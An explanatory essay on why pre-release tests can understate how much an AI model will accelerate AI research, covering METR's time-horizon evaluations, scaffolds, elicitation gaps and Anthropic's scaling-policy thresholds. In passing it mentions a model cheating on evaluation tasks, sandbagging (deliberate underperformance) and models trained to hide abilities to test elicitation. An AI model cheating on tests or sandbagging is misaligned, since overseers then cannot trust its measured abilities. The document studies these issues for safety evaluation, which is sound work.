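# Why tests before release can understate how much an AI model will speed up AI research

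## What is tested before release, and what the tests are meant to rule out

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some tests cover misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. Others cover the model's ability to do AI research itself: to write training code, run experiments and find improvements that go into the next model. In its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that if AI sped up AI research enough, it could bring on every other threat in the framework very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone could assess them.

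A test of this kind measures what a model can do on one date, with one set of tools and one budget. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may stay the same afterwards, but people learn to do more with them. They write better software around the model, use more computing power on each task, or rearrange a research team's work to suit it. Within months, a model that looked harmless in testing can become a much better research assistant without any further training. Researchers disagree about how much better, and there is also good evidence for the opposite worry, that models do well on tests and then disappoint in real work.

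### One test from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, evaluates models from several developers. One of them is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in late 2025. The danger METR had in mind in that evaluation was AI systems that make AI researchers more than 10 times as fast as they would be with no AI assistance. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could build such systems within six months by developing this model further.

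The model attempted about 170 tasks. Ninety came from HCAST, a suite that covers software engineering, AI research, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The rest came from RE-Bench, a set of hard AI research problems that require experiments to score well, and SWAA, a set of short software tasks used mainly to measure the abilities of older models. METR had an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person, usually based on how long contractors had taken to do it.

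METR ran the model inside a scaffold (often called a harness), which is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. A scaffold consists of a loop, tools, memory and any helper agents. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. METR had never allowed a larger budget, but tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

METR used the successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with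 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about half an hour.

METR then checked whether its own choices had lowered its estimate. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. With Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, it fell below an hour, though METR could not run that comparison on exactly the same tasks. The estimate for the same weights therefore ranged from under one hour to nearly four, depending on the testers' choices.

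METR then projected how long the horizons of OpenAI's models could be by April 2026. It estimated how fast they had been growing, resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible futures, and took a value near the top of that range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other reasonable methods gave less than 20 hours, and METR thought the danger would require a longer horizon than that.

Twenty hours would not be enough, first because people still have to oversee the work. If a researcher hands all the coding to an AI but still spends a share *r* of the old working time reviewing, correcting and understanding the result, the speed-up can be at most 1/*r*. METR estimated that *r* is likely above 10% in at least some areas, which keeps the speed-up there below tenfold unless the AI can work with hardly any oversight. The second reason is that AI has done worse in practice than on tests.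 Agents that solved hour-long coding problems in METR's suite also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found little or no productivity benefit from AI. METR therefore treated the test result as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. It concluded that further development along the existing trend would pose low risk for six months, but said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

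The developer still decides what to do with such a finding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, for example, allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Otherwise, it required stronger safeguards before release.

METR's procedure is a rule-out evaluation, a test chosen so that a low score shows the model is below a danger threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is above it. Anthropic described this problem in biology when it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high.

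A low score is reassuring only if nobody can get much more out of the model than the testers did. To judge this, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify that assurance.

### The score, the best result and the speed-up

People often read too much into a time horizon, and a METR note by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors lists the common mistakes. A four-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a task takes, not to how long the model can work alone, and the model usually gets through that work much faster. The figure is also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also vary by field, and those on visual computer use were 40 to 100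 times shorter than those on software and research tasks.

A time horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. The author argues that estimating the speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand. Doubling the horizon does not halve that time, because a stronger model tends to fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

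It helps, then, to keep three quantities apart:

- the score that the testers measured on the day;
- the best result that the same weights could give, with a stated amount of effort, by a stated date;
- the speed-up of research when people use the model.

Elicitation is the effort, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra computing power, to get a model to show the most it can do. If *S* is the model's measured score and *B*(*e*, *t*) is the best result with effort *e* by date *t*, the elicitation gap is *B*(*e*, *t*) − *S*. For time horizons, a ratio is more natural than a difference. The definition has to include the effort and the date because the size of the gap depends on both. For example, a weekend of prompt-writing and a year of work by a large engineering team will give very different results.

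How much effort testers should assume a user will make depends on the danger. In tests for weapons risks, they try to match what a plausible attacker could manage. For AI research, the relevant user is the developer itself, whose engineers and data centres are hard to match in a test of a few weeks.

A model's potential speed-up is how much faster AI research could go if people used the model as well as possible. Its realized speed-up is how much faster research goes as people actually use it. A model can have a large potential speed-up and a small realized one for months because nobody has yet worked out how to organize research around it.

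A safety margin is the distance between the measured level at which a developer acts and the level it thinks dangerous. If a developer acts at level *A* and considers level *D* dangerous, a model that scores just under *A* stays below *D* only if its elicitation gap is smaller than *D* − *A*. Several companies have written such margins into their frameworks, and some have since removed them. In METR's figures, the margin from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is a factor of a little over seven. The projected progress of newer models up to April 2026 accounted for a factor of five, which left roughly one and a half for everything else, including any failure to get the most out of the model. The projection was deliberately aggressive and METR placed the real danger somewhere above 20 hours, so the real margin was probably larger. Still, in this method the same margin has to cover both new models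 and better use of old ones.

### Why testers miss some of what a model can do

Some of the gap arises because testers leave out techniques that already exist at the time of the test. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Testers can fix this kind of shortfall with more time and care.

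The other cause is that new tools, new methods and bigger budgets become available after the test, which more careful testing cannot fix. Such additions, when made after a model's main training, are called post-training enhancements. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new round of comprehensive tests after six months of accumulated enhancements, even if the company had not trained a much larger model in the meantime. Even an honest test that used every known technique would miss this part of the gap, so a tester who wants to cover it in advance has to forecast later enhancements.

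Whatever the cause, the extra ability can come from better scaffolds and tools, such as a command line, internet access, memory that lasts through a long task, or several copies of the model that criticize one another's work. It can also come from more inference compute, the computing power used when a model runs, which allows longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents. Prompting can help too, and may be as simple as telling the model to break the task into steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes techniques of all these kinds and warns that testers who don't use them may significantly underestimate a model.

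The last route is for skilled teams to redesign their work around the model. They might split projects into pieces that a machine can check, or run twenty experiments where they used to choose one. This can speed up research without changing any benchmark score, so a task suite like METR's is unlikely to detect it. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is a different cause of low scores and needs different tests.

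### What counts as too fast

METR's threshold, a speed-up of researchers by more than 10 times, is only one possible choice, and Anthropic has changed its own threshold repeatedly. In March 2025 Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and a higher one at dramatic acceleration. Because the lower threshold describes a worker's job, a model could in principle be tested against it task by task, but this became hard in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence.

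Version 3.0 of the policy, from the same month, replaced the comparison with a worker with a measure of pace, which was compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April 2, clarified that the company meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Its example starts from a normal year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years of progress in one would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the output.

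Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, is stricter. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling compared both with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest pace it had sustained without them, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Separately, models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the competitive cost.

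Anthropic notes in its changelog that, under the July revision, the threshold would remain uncrossed even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, as long as other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall trend flat. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which would not look like a flat trend. A model's potential speed-up could therefore be large while the company correctly reports, by its own definition, that the threshold has not been crossed. METR (2026) had already objected, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation.

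Two measures of acceleration at Anthropic gave very different results in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If taken at face value, the productivity figure would put Anthropic past METR's tenfold threshold, while the benchmark figure is just short of Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. But the productivity figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR also cautioned that the acceleration in benchmark scores might hold only for well-specified tasks that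 a computer can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

On November 9 Anthropic published its judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, it declared the threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reached this conclusion from its expectations about later models and the general pace of its progress, not from what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress. A low score for one model before release therefore cannot by itself rule out a doubling in the pace of a whole research programme. The forecasts behind the November 10 declaration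 are not public.

### Use inside the company comes first

For many dangers, release is the natural deadline for testing, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. The people best placed to speed up AI research with a new model, however, work for the company that trained it, and they can start before the public knows the model exists. METR made this point in 2025 and accounted for it in its projection for OpenAI by allowing for similarly capable models that might already have been in use internally.

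This was happening by late 2026. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased and had finished training at intervals between July and October. Their users were Anthropic's own staff, who know the models well and can rebuild the tools around them. Such users are the most likely to close the elicitation gap quickly, and they can start before a release test begins.

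Outsiders tend to learn late that a model may have crossed a company's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed. Readers cannot easily judge between these views because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*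 (2026).

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. Its periodic risk reports must include any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But the model may have been in use for some time before Anthropic makes that determination. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require earlier checks. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploy it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

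## Theoretical estimates of the gap

Checks before internal use would come earlier than release tests, but testers would still have to allow for what people later get the model to do. Some researchers have tried to estimate how large that allowance should be without running new experiments, by reanalysing published benchmark results or reasoning from simple models of how research speeds up.

### Converting a gain into training compute

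A better prompt might add ten points on a maths benchmark, and a web browser might add ten points on a test of factual knowledge. The scores alone don't show which is the bigger improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would have improved performance as much as the enhancement did. The calculation has four steps:

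1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One example is a verifier, a copy of a model fine-tuned to judge whether a solution to a mathematical word problem is correct. The original model writes 100 solutions, and the one the verifier rates highest becomes the answer. A model with 6 billion weights did better with a verifier than a model with 175 billion weights did without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. The data don't show how much more, and many of the published figures are also lower limits.

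When an enhanced model scores between two plain models, we can estimate how much extra compute would give the same gain if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one comparison, 200 times more training compute raised a maths score by 20 percentage points. Training the verifier on human judgments of each reasoning step, instead of only on the final answer, raised it by 8 points. On that assumption, the change in verifier training had the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

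Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the compute used for any extra training as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the enhanced model as a multiple of the original model's.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
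| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on its failures | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 candidates | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on coding puzzles it wrote and solved itself | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | unchanged |

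Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance as much as more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, though this figure excludes the labour of developing the method.

Anthropic gives a ninefold effective scaleup as an example of a normal year of progress. At that rate, a gain of 5 is worth roughly nine months of progress and a gain of 20 roughly sixteen months. But this conversion assumes that the enhancement helps as broadly as extra training does, and it usually doesn't. For example, the model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine also had a translation tool, but it did not improve significantly at translation.

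Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't put much confidence in any single figure. Some of the comparisons involve models that differ in more than training compute, and the inventors of a method may have chosen benchmarks on which it does well. A figure can also be high when an enhancement helps only a little, if extra training helps even less. For one combination of data cleaning and majority voting, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of their estimates from this method as implausibly high. Gains for agents often can't be expressed as extra training compute at all, because a model without tools can't run code or browse the web however long its developer trains it.

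Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong. An agent may use tools, careful prompts and a verifier at once, but Davidson and colleagues suspect, though they had too little data to check, that each addition to the same task brings a smaller gain than the one before.

The survey also predates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Asking such a model to think step by step presumably adds much less than it did in 2023, because the model already does so, but extra computing power at the time of use probably adds more. The survey is good evidence that cheap additions can matter a great deal, but its multipliers shouldn't be used without adjustment to set a safety margin for a 2026 model.

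A safety margin also depends on how fast enhancements improve after a model's release. Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel tried to forecast this for SaferAI, a quantitative risk assessment organisation. They focused on models whose weights are public or stolen, because others can keep improving the system around such a model and the developer can't take it back. They estimated a rate of improvement but called it very rough, and described their write-up as context for future experiments. They mainly concluded that the existing data can't support a good forecast. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an average over unrelated benchmarks.

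### Where later gains come from

By 2026 some of the enhancements in the 2023 survey had become ordinary parts of training a model. Training on human ratings, for example, is now standard. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore count only what comes on top of standard training. They call these improvements non-model gains and divide the present ones by source:

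- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power when the model runs.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompting and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer or testers don't have, such as classified data or specialized hardware.

They write about asset gain mainly with governments in mind, but their definition would also cover a company's private code and records of failed experiments when an outside group does the testing. A model would need these materials to be a good research assistant inside that company.

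Inference gain looks like the easiest of these gains to predict, because studies have found regular relationships between computing power and performance. Systems gain is harder to predict because it depends on somebody inventing a better scaffold. Even the present level of asset gain is difficult to measure. So the part of the elicitation gap that comes from skilled engineering is among the hardest to estimate in advance.

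Goemans and colleagues also argue that complex scaffolds become more useful as base models improve. Stronger models no longer need simple aids, but they may gain more from a scaffold with several agents and many tools, which weaker models cannot use well. Davidson and colleagues noticed something similar in 2023, when step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones and small models struggled to learn to use tools. If this holds, the elicitation gap grows with each generation, and a margin that was wide enough for last year's model will be too narrow for this year's.

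An opposing view is that the base model remains the main limit on what any scaffold can do. The best-known successes of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier. Google's Big Sleep, for example, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. If so, a test of the base model still captures most of what matters. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the most advanced systems still depend on the best models.

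That reply is strong for weapons and hacking, where more capable users mean more possible attackers. It is weaker for the acceleration of AI research, where the user to worry about is the developer, which already has the best model. The dispute there is about how much a good scaffold adds to the strongest model available. Theory doesn't settle that, and a different scaffold can also lower performance, as OpenAI's own scaffold did when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

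### From task ability to research speed

Suppose a better scaffold lets a model take over somewhat more of the work in a research project. The effect on the speed of the whole project can be much larger than the effect on the model's abilities. Let AI do a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leave the rest as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *s* for the untouched part and *s*/*k* for the part that AI speeds up, so

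speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The following values show how it behaves.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Suppose the testers' tools let a model do 80% of the work at 20 times the old speed, and a year later the developer's engineers get the same model to do 95% at that speed. The potential speed-up rises from 4.2 to 10.3, past METR's tenfold threshold. The gain comes from cutting the share of work left to people from 20% to 5%. Making the model infinitely fast at the original 80% would have raised the speed-up only to 5.

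The same improvement raises the speed-up much less for a weaker model. Increasing *s* from 50% to 65% at the same speed raises the speed-up from 1.9 to 2.6. An elicitation gap that made little difference when models did half of the work can therefore matter a lot once they do most of it. No benchmark measures *s* directly. METR's suite measures success on separate tasks, not the share of a real research programme that consists of such tasks.

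The formula also assumes that a project needs all its parts in fixed proportions. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, treats this as the case with the smallest speed-up. The speed-up can be higher, up to *k* itself, if people can get the same value by doing more of the fast work and less of the slow work. For example, if AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times faster, output rises by 8.7% under the formula, by 17.5% if the person keeps dividing their time as before, and by 400% if the fast work can fully replace the rest.

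Some evidence suggests that the strict case is too strict for AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that gives his own opinion, argues that this couldn't happen if researchers used to spend half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, because even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. But much of the extra code may be worth little. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly make new tasks worth doing. Someone who gets an eight-hour literature review in five minutes every day has not doubled their output, because they would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews.

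### Review time and scarce computing power

The review time that METR pointed to limits *k*. *k* can be 20 only if *r*, the share of the old working time that people still spend on review, is at most 5%, but METR thought it was likely above 10% in some areas. If *k* is 10, covering 95% of the work gives a speed-up of 6.9, and only complete coverage gives 10.

The amount of review needed depends on how often the model fails. On METR's projection to April 2026, agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert program for a new board game, unless they became much more reliable. A researcher who expects that many failures has to check everything. This argument is strong for a given model in a given set-up, but elicitation can also change *r*. Automatic tests, or a second model that looks for errors, might reduce the time people spend on review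 without changing the weights.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI assistants don't create more of it. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every employee. One of the main conclusions was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in thinking. Finding better algorithms often means running tests that use a lot of compute, and the copies would have to wait for them.

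Kwa estimates this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The speed-up of research as a whole is roughly the speed-up of researchers to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. With compute held fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. In the example above, the increase in researchers' speed-up from 4.2 to 10.3 would increase the speed-up of research from about 2.2 to 3.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion, and the exponents are rough. Still, under any formula of this form, a given elicitation gap affects AI progress less than it affects researchers' productivity.

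The formula also assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can, using data they collected on wages, staff numbers and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This elasticity is above 1 if the two inputs can readily replace each other and near 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions.

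Two reasonable models gave opposite results. With research compute measured directly, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so a company short of compute could get by with more thinking, such as better experiment design. With compute measured as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra AI labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

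The data, only 27 observations with one for each company and year, can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how OpenAI split its compute spending between research and training in 2024, and had to assume the same ratio for every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of possible large experiments never changed. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still calls the evidence on compute mixed, since it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

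Human labour, data and the compute for training and running models can also limit research, and faster research doesn't necessarily lead to further acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. The threshold was at least 15% for each extra point on a capability index maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was 9% per point, though they think it has been rising. The estimate is based on productivity gains that engineers reported, so it reflects realized speed-up and would miss anything people had not yet learned to do with the models they had.

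### Whether a test can set an upper limit

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do it with that prompt, scaffold and budget. To treat the failure as an upper limit, a tester would have to claim that the model would also fail with every other set-up, including ones nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a measured capability as a lower bound on what is possible and to keep a safety margin above it. Goemans and colleagues say the absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to determine, and would rather ask what a user with given resources could achieve in a given time.

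METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on how useful a model is in real work. This is compatible with tests understating the best score that anyone could get from the model. That score may well be higher than the measured one, while the model is less useful in a messy research project than the measured score suggests. METR bases its position on experience with earlier agents, which is strong evidence about the next few months but weaker evidence about a team that has spent a year arranging its projects to suit the model.

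Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a more modest kind of upper limit. It needs to cover only what the likely users could do under fixed conditions, not everything that anyone might ever do. A test team stands in for those users and tries as hard as it can. If the team is larger and more skilled than the users, its best result is a reasonable limit on theirs. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too.

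In the notation of the elicitation gap, Redwood Research claims that testers can put a limit on *B*(*e*, *t*) when both the effort *e* and the date *t* are fixed. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the purely logical objection. But the approach works much better for testing terrorism risk than for testing AI research, where the test team has to stand in for the developer's whole research staff. That staff may outnumber the test team, know the model better and keep rebuilding their tools after the test ends. Redwood Research itself says that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

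When conditions keep changing, the paper recommends forecasting improvements, watching for them, and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. Each result then has to remain valid only until the next test. This requires the model to stay secure on the developer's servers, because a developer that has lost control of the weights can't respond to a worse result. A developer that uses its own model for research can meet that condition, but it has to repeat the tests at least as often as its engineers improve their tools.

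Even under fixed conditions, testers may not think of the best way to use a model. Agents on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like people might have made them worse. Testers can check an elicitation method by training a model to hide a known ability and then seeing whether the method recovers it. Success shows that the method can restore performance up to a level already observed, but not whether the model could exceed that level.

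## Experiments with different scaffolds and prompts around the same model

Researchers can directly measure how much a scaffold adds by keeping the model's weights fixed, running the same tasks with different software or instructions around the model, and comparing the scores. In some of these experiments, a scaffold that a company had tuned for its own model did no better than a simple loop, or did worse, but in others, changing the scaffold more than doubled the score.

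### METR's comparisons

In March 2024 METR published an early experiment on GPT-4. METR's draft protocol for testing models called for a safety margin to cover post-training enhancements, so it wanted a rough estimate of how much they could add. It put together 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, cloning a simple web game and answering difficult science questions using a browser.

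METR first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold that gave the model only a command line and Python. The version straight from pretraining completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At each step, the agent generated eight possible actions and took the one the reward model rated highest. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

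OpenAI's training had therefore helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 38% may also be too low, because METR had no access to the weights, could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. The result is better evidence of what a small outside team could do in 2023 than of what OpenAI could have done with the same model.

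Two years later, many people doubted that METR's general-purpose scaffolds could match commercial coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company has optimized for its own models. In February 2026 METR used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also used GPT-5 to compare Codex with METR's own Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

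METR resampled the results at random many times and checked which scaffold had the longer time horizon in each resample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex was probably the worse scaffold for GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR also looked for faults that might have lowered the scores of Claude Code and Codex. It restored credit for correct answers that its grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks, and it found that quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's result. Codex had also done worse in METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it cut the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to under an hour.

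Part of the explanation is probably that people use Claude Code and Codex interactively. The user checks in often, answers questions and corrects the agent, whereas in METR's tasks the agent works alone until it submits. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with a short report to the user, offering for example to commit its changes, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it used up most of them in a script that failed to print the answers. A user who was checking in might have caught any of these mistakes.

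Critics of METR's measurements reply that working programmers found coding agents far more useful at the end of 2025 than in the spring, and that many credited the scaffolds as much as the new models. If METR's scaffolds don't capture that change, the critics argue, its time horizons understate what people can do with current models. METR's experiment is good evidence against the narrow claim that Claude Code would greatly lengthen the measured horizon of Opus 4.5. It doesn't rule out the broader claim that the horizons understate what people can do with the models, because a scaffold that makes a model easier to direct and correct can save a programmer hours without helping the model finish anything alone.

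The comparison also doesn't rule out moderate gains. METR used ordinary GPT-5 in Codex instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit that scaffold better, but doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. It also thought that small fixes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might help moderately. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though, a doubling would have been more than the margin allowed for better elicitation.

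Product scaffolds can also improve results on autonomous tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The model passed 57.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2, a scaffold that Anthropic also used for other companies' models, and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Interactive design therefore can't fully explain METR's results. The gain might come from a good match between the model and its developer's scaffold, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also from OpenAI's Codex line, did much worse in Codex on METR's tasks.

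### The kernel test

The largest gain on an AI research task comes from the same system card. The task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one of the basic calculations in training or running a model. Faster kernels let a company do more with the same chips. Anthropic measures how many times faster its models make the kernel, and estimates that a human expert would need about one hour to reach a 4-fold speed-up, about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about forty hours to reach 300-fold.

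In Anthropic's standard scaffold, the best result from Opus 4.6 was 190-fold. In an experimental scaffold it was 427-fold. The second score is 2.2 times the first, but on Anthropic's scale the first represents slightly less than a day of expert work and the second more than a week. Anthropic took this as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model already had abilities that the company's usual tools failed to bring out. The finding made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the model was below the company's AI research threshold.

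Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, reached 399-fold in the standard scaffold, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. Opus 4.6 had done slightly better than this with an improved scaffold. Anyone who had seen only the standard result for Opus 4.6 would have underestimated it on this task by about a model generation.

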